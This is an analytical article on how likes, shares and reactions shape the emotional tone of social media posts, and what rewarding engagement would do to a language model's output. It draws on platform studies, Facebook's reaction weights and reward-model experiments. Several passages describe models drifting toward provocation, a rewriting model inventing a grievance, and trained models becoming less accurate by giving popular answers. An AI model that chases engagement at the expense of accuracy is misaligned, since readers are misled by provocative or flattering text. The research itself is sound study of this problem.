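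Outrage combines anger with the judgment that someone has done wrong. McLoughlin and Brady (2024) studied more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets, and found that outrage helped misinformation spread at least as strongly as it helped trustworthy news. In experiments, people were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first if it outraged them. A reward for shares could therefore favour a first line that provokes outrage, whatever the rest of the text said.

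This evidence for a provocative model is stronger than the evidence from disgust in the vaccine tweets, but it applies to fewer kinds of requests. A model rewarded with shares of political posts might learn to bring the other party into an answer about taxes, but the effect on nonpolitical requests, such as recipes, would be smaller. The reward would also have to be for sharing, since moral language in Upworthy's headlines lowered clicks. The evidence on clicks is mixed, though, because a separate exploratory analysis by Robertson and colleagues found more clicks for headlines that combined emotions into outrage.

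### Why sadness may cost likes

A like is also a message to the author and to anyone else who sees it. Its meaning is clear on a wedding photograph, but on news that someone's father has died it can look like approval of the death, so a sympathetic reader may avoid the button. *Once More with Feeling* (Burke and Develin, 2016) found that friends on Facebook answer sad posts with comments. A post with few likes may therefore still have moved its readers a great deal.

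Retweeting sad news is less awkward than liking it. Someone who retweets a report of deaths in a care home may be warning people or demanding action, and few would assume that the person is pleased. This could explain why, among the popular vaccine tweets, the highly retweeted ones showed more sadness and the highly liked ones showed less. The vaccine-tweet study did not test this explanation, however. The explanation also comes from posts between friends, whereas many of the vaccine tweets had thousands of likes, mostly from people who did not know the author.

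The social meaning of a like is probably only part of the reason sad content gets fewer likes. McDuff and Berger's viewers rated advertisements in a survey at home, where no friend could misunderstand them, and those who looked sad still gave lower ratings. Some people don't enjoy sad advertisements. A developer who sees only a count of likes can't tell readers who disliked a sad text from readers who valued it but felt uncomfortable clicking like.

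Facebook added reactions in February 2016, as described in *Facebook reactions in the context of politics and social issues*. Users could now click Love, Haha, Wow, Sad or Angry as well as Like, which gave them a quick way to acknowledge bad news without seeming to approve of it. Facebook's ranking system at first gave a reaction five times the weight of a like, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*.

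In Mexican election news, negative articles got 145% more Sad reactions and 28% more Angry ones than other articles, and about a third fewer Love reactions. But the average article had 352 likes, 76 Angry reactions and fewer than five Sad ones, so adding Sad reactions to likes would barely change the total, while adding Angry ones would change it considerably. The new buttons could therefore make up for lost likes on infuriating news far better than on sad news, at least in an election campaign marked by corruption and violence.

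A developer also has to decide how to treat the new buttons, because a Sad click may mean that a text was moving or only that its subject was sad. Rewarding every Sad click would encourage a model to make readers sad, but ignoring Sad clicks would leave the old problem with likes in place.

### From retweets to a trained model

The COVID-19 tweets are the most convenient for a calculation, because Luo and colleagues compare each emotion with neutral text and give a ratio. Joy multiplied retweets by 1.256 and sadness by 0.946. Suppose that a developer uses the logarithm of expected retweets as the reward. The gap in reward between a joyful text and a neutral one is then log 1.256, or about 0.228. Training multiplies the odds of the joyful text against the neutral one by

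exp(log 1.256 / β) = 1.256^(1/β)

When β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.256, the same factor as the retweets. When β is 0.1, that factor is raised to the tenth power, so the odds rise about 9.8-fold. The odds of sad text relative to neutral text fall to 0.946 of their original value when β is 1 and to about 0.57 when β is 0.1.

The effect on a model's overall output depends on how often it wrote each kind of text before. Suppose that the reference model writes tweets with the same mixture of emotions as the people in the study:

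| Strongest emotion | Reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 24.5% | 29.3% | 77.6% |
| Fear | 41.0% | 39.0% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 26.9% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Anger | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Sadness | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

With the weaker penalty, the model becomes overwhelmingly cheerful and almost never angry or sad. Most of the fall in sadness comes from the reward for joy. Even if sad tweets earned as many retweets as neutral ones, their share would drop from 2.6% to about 0.8%, because the probabilities have to add up to one and joyful tweets take up so much of the total.

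A small β also magnifies errors in the estimates. The 95% confidence interval for sadness runs from 0.723 to 1.237, so with β at 0.1, the odds of a sad tweet against a neutral one could fall to about 1/25 of their old value or rise more than eightfold. The estimate for preprints is more certain, and its ratio of 0.590 would cut the odds to about 1/200. Luo and colleagues also compared tweets about the same preprint with one another, which is closer to comparing answers to the same request. They found a similar ratio, 0.619, which would cut the odds to about 1/120.

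The calculation assumes that emotion causes the difference in retweets, that the reward model learns the ratios exactly, that training reaches its ideal end point and that the model's readers behave like Twitter users in early 2020. It gives all texts with the same emotion the same reward, but actual training would favour the joyful texts that scored best, which might be those announcing a cure. The reward also has to use a model's prediction of expected retweets, because many tweets get none and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

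The Upworthy results are better evidence of cause and effect, but the effects are much smaller. If the reward were the logarithm of the odds of a click, one standard deviation more sadness in a headline would raise the odds of the model writing that headline by about 7% with β at 0.1. β would have to be about 0.01 for those odds to double. The training would also make the model's headlines sadder.

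## Feeds ranked by engagement and people who learn from likes

Engagement already shapes human writing on social media in two ways that resemble methods of training language models. A feed ranked by predicted engagement selects from existing posts, much as best-of-n sampling selects from a model's drafts. People also see how many likes their own posts get and may write more of whatever does well, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

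### What Twitter's ranking selected

In early 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm picked for them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

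Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds. The table gives the average ratings of the authors' emotions, where 0 means "not at all" and 4 means "extremely".

| Author's emotion | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed | Difference, in standard deviations | Same difference, political tweets only |
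|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Sadness | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Anxiety | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Happiness | 1.31 | 1.33 | +0.02, could be chance | −0.06, could be chance |

The standard deviations measure how much the average rating varied between people's newest-first feeds. Ratings vary more between single tweets than between whole feeds, so the differences would look smaller in standard deviations of single-tweet ratings.

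Anger rose by more than half, but the ranked feed still contained more than twice as much happiness as anger. Sadness also rose, by more than a quarter, contrary to what the likes on vaccine tweets would predict. One reason may be that Twitter also predicted replies and lingering, which a sad tweet can get without being liked. Participants also rated each emotion separately, so an angry tweet about a killing could raise the scores for both anger and sadness.

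The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the extra anger came from the algorithm picking angrier tweets about politics. This makes the result more relevant to a language model, which has to write about the subject it is given.

However, news outlets post often, so they filled much more of the newest-first feed than of the engagement-ranked one. Replacing their headlines with personal comments could make a feed more emotional even if readers didn't prefer emotional posts. But personal comments would presumably also bring more happiness, and happiness hardly changed, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

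Milli and colleagues also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. People rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed. The team then built each person a third feed by taking about twenty tweets and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked feed.

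A reward based on what people say they want might therefore make a model's text less angry and less sad, but the model might still attack people its readers dislike. The third feed was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets available for the third feed.

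A later experiment suggests that people don't need hostile posts to enjoy a feed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a comparison of three feeds, using about 20 million posts analysed over two months. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

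### How Facebook weighted each reaction

Twitter's ranking shows the result of one mixture of signals. Facebook changed its mixture several times, and leaked documents record some of the numbers it used. In January 2018 the head of its News Feed, Adam Mosseri, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people".

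CNN Business describes an internal note that lists the points for the first half of that year. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a comment of some length 30. Facebook could then reduce the total if the people interacting were not close, for example by multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

The emoji reactions had been worth five likes since 2017, as Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported in the Washington Post. They trace the later changes:

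| Period | Like | Love | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that Angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation and other low-quality posts. A proposal late that year would have made Love and Sad worth four likes each because they seemed safer, but managers rejected it because they preferred not to treat emotions differently. Sad had the same weight as Angry until September 2020, when Facebook raised Sad slightly and stopped counting Angry.

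Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave every new reaction the same bonus, although the newspaper's headline singles out anger. Angry was also the least used, with 429 million clicks a week according to a 2020 document, compared with 11 billion Love clicks and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the Love clicks would have added about 25 times as many points as the Angry ones.

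The bonus for anger mattered most on posts where Angry clicks were concentrated. Under the weights of early 2018, the Angry reactions to the average article in the Mexican election study would have counted for 380 points, against 352 for its likes and fewer than 25 for its Sad reactions. From September 2020, the same Angry reactions would have counted for zero points.

If a developer uses reactions as a reward, their weights can determine whether a model becomes sadder or less sad. Suppose a sadder version of a post gets ten fewer likes and four more Sad clicks. With the 2017 weights, it gains 20 points and loses 10, so training would favour the sadder version. With the weights from September 2020, the same reactions gain it 8 points and lose it 10, so training would favour the less sad one. If the four extra clicks were Angry instead, the version that drew them would be 10 points ahead with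 the 2017 weights and 10 points behind after the change.

Friends tend to answer sad posts with comments, so a system that gives 30 points for a few words of condolence could favour sadness even if the post gets few likes. It would also favour arguments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti blamed the new ranking, though he was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience.

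The change seems to have helped Facebook at first. According to a CNN article carried by KEYT, a local television station, an internal note from 2019 credited the new metric with easing the company's engagement problem. But after Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before, according to Merrill and Oremus. Facebook made other adjustments at the same time, and their article gives no measurements of how angry or sad the posts themselves became.

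### Whether likes teach people outrage

Ranking promotes posts that people have already written, but if those people notice what does well and adapt, what they write changes too. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this for moral outrage in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained a classifier to detect outrage in tweets, counting anger, disgust or contempt if the tweet also expressed blame or a wish to punish. The classifier agreed with human labels on 75% of tweets.

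The researchers first collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed from a plane by force. The researchers tested whether the likes and shares each person received for outrage they expressed on one day predicted more outrage from them the next day. They adjusted for the person's follower count, how much the person tweeted, the previous week's outrage and the feedback on other tweets.

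When feedback for outrage doubled, people expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. A scandal that lasted several days might produce the same pattern, since it would raise both the feedback and the next day's outrage. The result held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days, but they acknowledge that these data cannot establish cause and effect.

The same analysis gives little reason to expect a similar effect on sadness. When the team analyzed negative sentiment in general (including fear and sadness) instead of outrage, feedback had a smaller effect among the Kavanaugh tweeters and none among the United Airlines tweeters. They did not test sadness separately.

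Two experiments, each with 120 participants, then tested cause and effect on a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network, which were either mostly outraged or all neutral. In each of 30 rounds, they chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet on the same topic, reposted one, and saw how many likes it got. They could earn a bonus for collecting likes.

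In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Among people who had seen the neutral feed, the odds of choosing the outraged tweet rose by about 10% per round, which compounds to roughly a sixteenfold increase over 29 steps. Among people who had seen the outraged feed, the odds rose by only 4% per round. They had less to learn, because in the first round they were already choosing the outraged tweet about five times as often as the neutral one.

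These experiments show that people can learn from likes which posts to choose. They are weaker evidence of how people behave outside the laboratory, because the researchers decided which tweets would be popular, told participants to work out the network's tastes and paid them for likes. Participants also reposted ready-made tweets and did not have to express outrage in their own words. All were liberals choosing between tweets that took liberal positions.

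### Tests on other platforms

Most later studies measured hate speech or toxicity (rude and disrespectful language), so they are related tests rather than exact replications. *Social Approval and Network Homophily as Motivators of Online Toxicity* (Jiang, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that people learn from approval. On X, users' toxicity rose after they received more approval than expected, especially retweets, and fell after they received less. The sample was narrow, consisting of about 3,000 anti-immigrant users, according to USC Viterbi. According to The Conversation's *Online likes for toxic social media posts prompt more and more hateful*, Yotam Shmargad and colleagues found something similar on newspaper websites, where people whose antisocial comments won upvotes became more likely to post others.

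Results from two lightly moderated platforms suggest the opposite. In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 hateful posts on Gab and followed more than a million later posts by the same people. Likes were followed by less toxicity in the short term, while dislikes were followed by more, even over the next three months.

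In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) analysed about 110 million Parler messages and found that the link between upvotes and later hate speech varied with the time span. People who got more upvotes than usual on a hateful post were slightly less likely to use hate speech in their next post, but used more of it the following week. Over a month or longer, they found no detectable relationship for posts. Comments followed the same pattern at first, but over three or six months, more upvotes went with less hate speech.

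Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often post again before the upvotes arrive, which might explain why the effect takes a week to appear. The users of Gab and Parler may also have had little left to learn from feedback, since Brady and colleagues had found that it mattered less to people in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. Neither idea explains why dislikes made people more hateful.

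The most informative causal evidence from outside a laboratory comes from a large Japanese question-and-answer site that added a kind of like button without warning. *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization* (Goto and Tsuru, 2025) compared people who had public social media profiles, which it took as a sign of wanting approval, with people who did not. It looked only at answers to questions posted before the change, so the button could not have affected the questions.

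Toxicity among the approval-seekers rose by 0.22 standard deviations relative to the others. Three months later the site let people exchange their likes for coupons, and the estimated rise was 0.49. But these more toxic users lost more likes from everyone else than they gained from other toxic users. Goto and Tsuru argue that these users had misread the community, because their toxicity rose only when the site's top page displayed toxic posts that had received likes.

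Seeing less hostility may not be enough to make most people less hostile. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which a platform stopped personalising the ranking for some users, which changed how many toxic posts they saw. Those who had previously seen the most toxic content shared fewer toxic posts, but the number shared by the others hardly changed.

### How a trained model differs from a person seeking likes

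The main lesson for language models is that learning from engagement does not inherently favor anger. In their second experiment, Brady and colleagues rewarded people who had seen the neutral feed for choosing neutral tweets, and their odds of choosing one rose by about 6% per round. The corresponding increase for people rewarded for outrage was 3%. *Beyond Likes* (2025) similarly describes a study in which likes from peers led people to select popular comments, while feedback based on expert standards led them to select better ones. A model would likewise become provocative only if provocative text earned more reward than the alternatives.

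The size of the effects in people does not carry over to models. On Twitter, doubling the feedback for outrage was associated with only 2–3% more outrage the next day. Suppose a model's outraged answer earns twice as much engagement as a calm one. If the reward is the logarithm of expected engagement, as in the COVID-19 calculation, ideal training would double the odds of the outraged answer against the calm one with β at 1, and multiply them by 1,024 with β at 0.1. The comparison is uneven because it sets one day of a person's life against the end of a model's training, but people also have opinions and habits that likes barely change.

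The model also gets far more feedback than people do. Participants in the experiments had 30 rounds, and an ordinary user sees one noisy count of likes for each post and can't tell how a calmer version would have done. A training run of 2,000 steps with 512 drafts per step scores more than a million texts and can compare several answers to the same request. The reward model's scores also aren't affected by timing or a celebrity's retweet. Training can therefore pick up preferences too slight for any human author to notice, and it can pick up the reward model's mistakes just as reliably.

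More accurate feedback could make a model less provocative than people are. The approval-seekers on the Japanese site became toxic because they overestimated how many readers would approve. A reward model trained on everyone's likes would have scored toxic answers lower, because they lost likes overall, and training on those scores would have discouraged such answers. If the developer had used only the likes from other toxic users, training would have encouraged them. Developers can choose whose reactions to count, while a human author usually writes for a fairly stable circle of followers.

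Reputation is harder to replace when training a language model. On the Japanese site, people who could be identified from details such as their job or employer did not become more toxic when the site introduced the like button. A language model has no job to lose and no friends to embarrass. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is a poor substitute because it depends on how far the probabilities move, regardless of whether the new text is an insult or a harmless joke. The developer has a reputation, but it affects training only if the developer builds it in, for example by subtracting points for insults.

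*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) studied X and, according to its title, found that people did not engage more with posts that could hurt their reputations when their likes were hidden. Fear of being seen may therefore restrain people who like posts less than it restrains people who write them under their own names.

Finally, people can change the subject. Brady and colleagues counted outraged tweets, so a Twitter user could raise the count by commenting on more scandals without writing more angrily about any of them. A model asked about soup can't switch to a scandal. The simulated Twitter is a better comparison for a model, because participants always chose between two tweets on the same topic. But those topics were all political disputes, where an outraged version is easy to find. A model would learn to be provocative about soup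 only if it produced an outraged answer during training and readers liked it.

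## Reward models trained on posts from X, Bluesky and Mastodon

Whether provocative text earns more reward than the alternatives depends on the platform and on whether a developer counts likes or shares. Törnberg trained separate reward models on likes and shares from X, Bluesky and Mastodon, then checked what kinds of text each model scored highly. Törnberg asks what politicians and other writers might learn from the attention their posts receive, but a developer could use the same reward models to train a language model.

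### The posts and the adjustment

Törnberg searched X for common English words at random moments between October 2023 and September 2025. Removing plain retweets and low-quality text left 812,979 posts. Another 950,050 came from large English-language servers on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that mostly show the newest posts first. The last 500,000 came from a collection of Bluesky posts that Failla and Rossetti describe in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024). Bluesky lets people choose between feeds, including ones that other users built. All three samples cover posts on any subject, not just politics.

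The Bluesky posts are the oldest, ending in March 2024. Bluesky was invitation-only for about its first year and had 5 million users in February 2024. It has changed a lot since then. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026), a study of Bluesky posts about Donald Trump, collected 241,389 posts from 2023 and 30.9 million from 2025. The Bluesky results may therefore describe the tastes of early users better than those of current users.

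To adjust for followers and timing, Törnberg fitted an equation of this form for each platform and signal:

log(engagement) = a + b × log(followers) + hour + weekday + month + residual

The reward is the residual, the part that the other terms don't predict. Suppose posts from accounts with 1,000 followers typically get 10 likes on a Tuesday evening. A post that gets 20 has a residual of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that gets 5 has a residual of about −0.69. A celebrity's post that gets 20,000 likes instead of the expected 10,000 would also have a residual of about 0.69.

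### How well the words predict engagement

The accuracy of the reward models varied by platform and signal. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual residuals on held-out posts.

| Signal | X | Bluesky | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.305 | 0.290 | 0.585 |
| Shares | 0.364 | 0.447 | 0.504 |
| Shares of posts without links | 0.241 | no model | no model |
| Likes and shares added together | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.581 |
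| Views | 0.524 | no model | no model |

The predictions account for about 34% of the variation in likes on Mastodon, but only about 6% of the variation in shares of link-free posts on X (both figures are squared correlations). On X, the models did almost as well on posts by authors absent from the training data, so they had not simply memorised which authors were popular.

On all three platforms, the model for likes and shares combined has nearly the same accuracy as the model for likes alone, probably because likes far outnumber shares, as they did for the vaccine tweets.

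Törnberg trained the extra model on link-free posts because people may share a link for the article behind it, whatever the post says. ScienceBlog's *Lower Quality News Gets More Clicks Across Platforms* describes a study, led by Mohsen Mosleh, of nearly 11 million posts with news links on seven platforms. When the same user posted several links, those to lower-quality news sources drew more engagement. A reward model trained on such posts could learn to reward the wording that tends to accompany lower-quality news, even if readers were responding to the news itself.

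Törnberg removed posts with links from the X sample, about a quarter of the total, but kept them in the Mastodon sample, where they made up almost half. The study adjusted for the number of links in each post when comparing kinds of text, but some of the difference between shares on X and on Mastodon may still come from what people link to.

### Likes and shares reward different text

Next, Törnberg scored up to 300,000 posts per platform on 85 measures of emotion, reasoning, hostility and other qualities. Several come from Perspective, a Google tool that rates text for qualities such as toxicity, respect and nuance. Törnberg then calculated the partial correlation between each measure and the reward model's predictions, adjusting for the post's length, links, punctuation, follower count and timing. Partial correlations run from −1 to 1.

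| Quality of the text | Likes on all three platforms | Shares on X, no links | Reposts on Bluesky | Boosts on Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story | +0.17 to +0.26 | −0.22 | slightly negative | −0.05 |
| Affinity (a shared interest or outlook) | +0.14 to +0.32 | −0.17 | slightly negative | +0.08 |
| Compassion | positive | no figure | slightly negative | +0.09 |
| Respect | positive | −0.21 | no figure | no figure |
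| Nuance | no figure | −0.15 | slightly negative | +0.14 |
| Reasoning | no figure | −0.09 | no figure | +0.18 |
| Emotional intensity | −0.02 to +0.22 | no figure | −0.12 | no figure |
| Insults | no figure | +0.11 to +0.12 | small | +0.04 |
| Attacks on a group's identity | no figure | +0.11 to +0.12 | small | +0.06 |

On X, a personal story raises the predicted likes and lowers the predicted shares. Training a language model on likes from X would push it towards friendly first-person writing, while training it on shares from X would push it towards insults and away from respect and nuance. Shares from Bluesky would favour a neutral tone, and shares from Mastodon would favour careful argument and, slightly, attacks.

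The qualities that earn likes are also more consistent across platforms than those that earn shares. When Törnberg compared these qualities on X and Mastodon, the correlation between the platforms was 0.74 for likes and 0.01 for shares. Even for likes, a reward model loses much of its accuracy on another platform. The best transfer was from Mastodon to Bluesky, where the Mastodon likes model kept 61% of the accuracy of Bluesky's own model. This is a correlation of only about 0.18.

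These qualities explain a fairly small part of what the reward models learned. All 85 measures together account for 11.1% of the variation in predicted shares of link-free posts on X. Most of the rest may come from subject matter, which a language model answering set questions could not change to raise its reward.

### Why people share posts they would not like

Personal stories may do badly on shares because readers have little reason to pass on a friend's account of a bad day at work when most of their own followers don't know the friend. Insults may be rewarded because Törnberg's count of shares on X includes quote posts, in which people add their own comments, and these can attack the original post.

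*From Detection to Characterization* (2026) studied ragebait, posts written to make people angry, on Japanese X. It classified 63% of the quote posts aimed at ragebait as negative, compared with 23% of those aimed at other posts, and found disgust in 69% of the ragebait quotes. Unlike the count for X, the count for Bluesky includes only reposts without a comment. Part of the apparent taste for insults on X may therefore come from readers condemning them, but a language model trained on the total would still learn to write insults.

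Embarrassment about being seen to like an insulting post is probably not the main reason likes and shares differ. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* found that when X hid who had liked a post, likes on risky posts did not detectably rise compared with reposts of the same posts.

X's ranking of posts could also explain these results, since Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured angry political tweets. Törnberg's model of views gives some evidence against this. Insults were only weakly associated with predicted views but were associated with more predicted shares. Positive emotion was associated with slightly fewer predicted views but more predicted likes. If the results only reflected how many people saw each post, views, likes and shares should all have moved in the same direction. However, view counts don't measure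 whether X showed a post to the people most likely to share it.

### What the models imply about sadness

Törnberg's 85 measures include the NRC Emotion Lexicon and a classifier based on GoEmotions, both of which score sadness, joy, disgust and anger separately. The article itself discusses broader measures, such as positive emotion and emotional intensity, and gives no coefficients for those four emotions. The full list of coefficients is in a supplement.

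The broader measures give conflicting evidence about sadness. Posts with more positive emotion tended to get more likes on all three platforms, which fits the finding that people liked sad vaccine tweets less. But posts with personal stories or compassion also tended to get more likes, as did emotionally intense posts on X and Mastodon. A post about a parent's death could score highly on all three of these qualities. A language model trained on likes might therefore avoid gloomy remarks about the news but still write movingly about grief.

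The results for shares match the vaccine tweets less closely. The highly retweeted vaccine tweets had an excess of joy, whereas positive emotion was associated with fewer predicted shares on X. Each result could be right for its own sample, since the two samples differ in subject and were collected at least two and a half years apart, and Törnberg's excludes links.

### The limit on toxicity

Perspective scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the share of readers who would call the text toxic (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*). Törnberg sorted the posts on each platform into ten groups of equal size, from least to most toxic, and compared the groups' average predicted reward.

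On X, the predicted reward for likes rose up to the sixth group, where toxicity averaged about 0.14, and then fell. The reward for likes and shares combined followed the same pattern. On Bluesky, both rewards peaked at a toxicity of about 0.31. A little rudeness therefore went with a higher reward than none, but severe abuse went with a lower one.

The peak on X is quite mild. About one reader in seven would call a post at that level toxic, and the 5 million American political tweets that Habibi and colleagues scored had a higher average toxicity, at 0.19. The 1% of X posts with the highest predicted rewards were milder still, with a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all the posts that Törnberg scored.

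As β shrinks, training concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards, so the top 1% of posts matters more. On X, those answers resemble the mild posts in the top 1% more than the slightly rude ones in the sixth group. Training with a small β could therefore produce a model less toxic than the average user, provided the model stays close to the kinds of posts people write.

The figure for the top 1% also comes from the reward for likes and shares combined, which is mostly a reward for likes, so it doesn't set the same limit on a reward for shares alone. On Mastodon, the predicted reward was higher for the most toxic group, but very toxic posts were rare there, and Törnberg suggests that some may have been quoting politicians. The highest-scoring Mastodon posts mostly had low toxicity too.

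Habibi and colleagues studied the opposite change, making toxic tweets politer. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, rewrite political tweets with a toxicity above 0.5 while changing as little as possible, which lowered the average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26. They then used a separate model, trained on a million political tweets, to predict how many likes and retweets the rewrites would have received. The predictions were slightly higher than what the original tweets had received.

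This seems to contradict Törnberg's data from X, where shares rewarded toxicity. But Habibi and colleagues used tweets from 2014 to early 2022, and they point out that Twitter may have been hiding toxic ones at the time. Their rewrites also started from tweets that most readers would have called toxic, so the results show little about the effect of mild rudeness. The comparison is uneven too, because it sets predicted counts for the rewrites against real counts for the originals.

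### Rewriting neutral statements

Törnberg then tested how reward models choose between versions of the same message. He started with nine neutral statements, some about everyday matters and others resembling news or official notices. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, rewrote each one in eight styles: sensational, angry, conflictual, populist, moralised, personal, positive and informational. For each platform, the reward model for combined likes and shares picked the version with the highest predicted reward.

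Two limits controlled how far a rewrite could depart from the original. The first was on similarity of meaning, measured with a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The strict version of the test required a similarity of at least 0.78, where 1 means identical, and the loose version required 0.65. The second limit was on word overlap, measured as the number of content words the two texts shared divided by the number of different content words across both. This had to be at least 0.45 in the strict version and 0.30 in the loose one. A rewrite that kept all six content words of a short statement could therefore add up to seven new ones under the strict limit and fourteen under the loose one.

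| | X | Bluesky | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in predicted reward, strict limits | 0.087 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Gain in predicted reward, loose limits | 0.396 | 0.457 | 0.591 |

The reward is on a logarithmic scale. Assuming natural logarithms, the gains under the strict limits correspond to about 9–10% more engagement, and those under the loose limits to about 49% more on X, 58% on Bluesky and 81% on Mastodon. The loose limits also preserved less of the original meaning, with average similarity to the original between 0.72 and 0.74, compared with about 0.94 under the strict limits.

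One statement reported that parliament would review a new housing plan the following month. The winning version for Mastodon under the loose limits kept this news but added that "it's infuriating that our homes and futures are being bargained over". The original doesn't mention bargaining, so GPT-5 mini made up the grievance. The added line is provocative, since an announcement about a parliamentary timetable gives no reason for fury.

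The loose winners were more personal than the strict winners on all three platforms and more often took a side. They were also less civil, especially on Bluesky and X. Moral and emotional framing increased most on Mastodon. People there boost careful reasoning, but the test combined likes and shares, and Mastodon's likes were strongly associated with emotional intensity. If Törnberg had used the model for shares alone, the winners on Mastodon might have been calmer and those on X more insulting.

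### What the rewriting test leaves open

None of the eight styles was sad, so the reward model never compared a sad version with a cheerful one. The test therefore can't show whether rewarding engagement would make text avoid sadness. Adding a mournful style would have been a simple way to find out. The nine statements were also neutral, and a fairer test would include some that call for sadness, such as a death notice.

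Törnberg did not check the rewrites for accuracy, and the two limits are a poor substitute. Changing "increased" to "reduced" in a sentence about a training programme would reverse its meaning but alter only one word, so the rewrite could easily pass both limits. The strict rewrites may therefore contain errors, and the loose ones probably contain more.

The gains are also predictions, and probably too high. The reward models learned from social media posts, but GPT-5 mini wrote the rewrites, and its style may make their scores less accurate. Picking the highest-scoring version makes this worse, because a version can score highest through error as well as real appeal.

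Törnberg did not show the rewrites to any readers. *Designed to Spread* (2025) did test a different system that rewrites tweets to help them spread. In that test, 100 X users each saw 100 pairs of original and rewritten tweets and chose which they would be more likely to retweet or reply to. They chose the rewritten text 64% of the time, but they did not have to share anything under their own names.

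### From choosing drafts to training

Choosing the best of eight drafts also changes a language model's output less than training can. A text can be chosen only if it is among the eight, so its probability can rise at most eightfold, however high its reward. Training has no such limit. With β at 0.1, training would raise the probability of a rewrite with the average loose gain on X, relative to that of the original statement, by a factor of exp(0.396 / 0.1), or about 52. With the average gain on Mastodon, the factor would be about 370.

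In one respect, though, Törnberg's test made provocation easier, because the instructions guaranteed an angry draft and a conflictual one.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit upvotes and downvotes to train language models, not just to choose between drafts. Their reward model learned from about 360,000 examples to predict, with 71% accuracy, whether a comment would get at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They then used it to train six models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

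When Scott and Roberts trained with ordinary chat prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth. This agrees with Törnberg's finding that the posts with the highest predicted rewards tend to be mild. When they used Reddit conversations as prompts instead, toxicity rose in three models and fell in the other three. The reward model was the same both times, so the kind of prompt affects whether a reward for approval makes a model more toxic.

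The models became milder in tone but less accurate. After training on chat prompts, all six did worse on a test of whether they avoid repeating common misconceptions. Their general knowledge declined only slightly, which suggests that the drop came more from learning to give popular answers than from forgetting the right ones.

Scott and Roberts optimized only weakly for the reward. They set β to 0.5, and their rewards ran from 0 to 1, so even ideal training could multiply the odds of one answer against another by at most exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. That is close to the eightfold limit for choosing among eight drafts. A smaller β could have changed toxicity and accuracy more, though not necessarily in the same direction.

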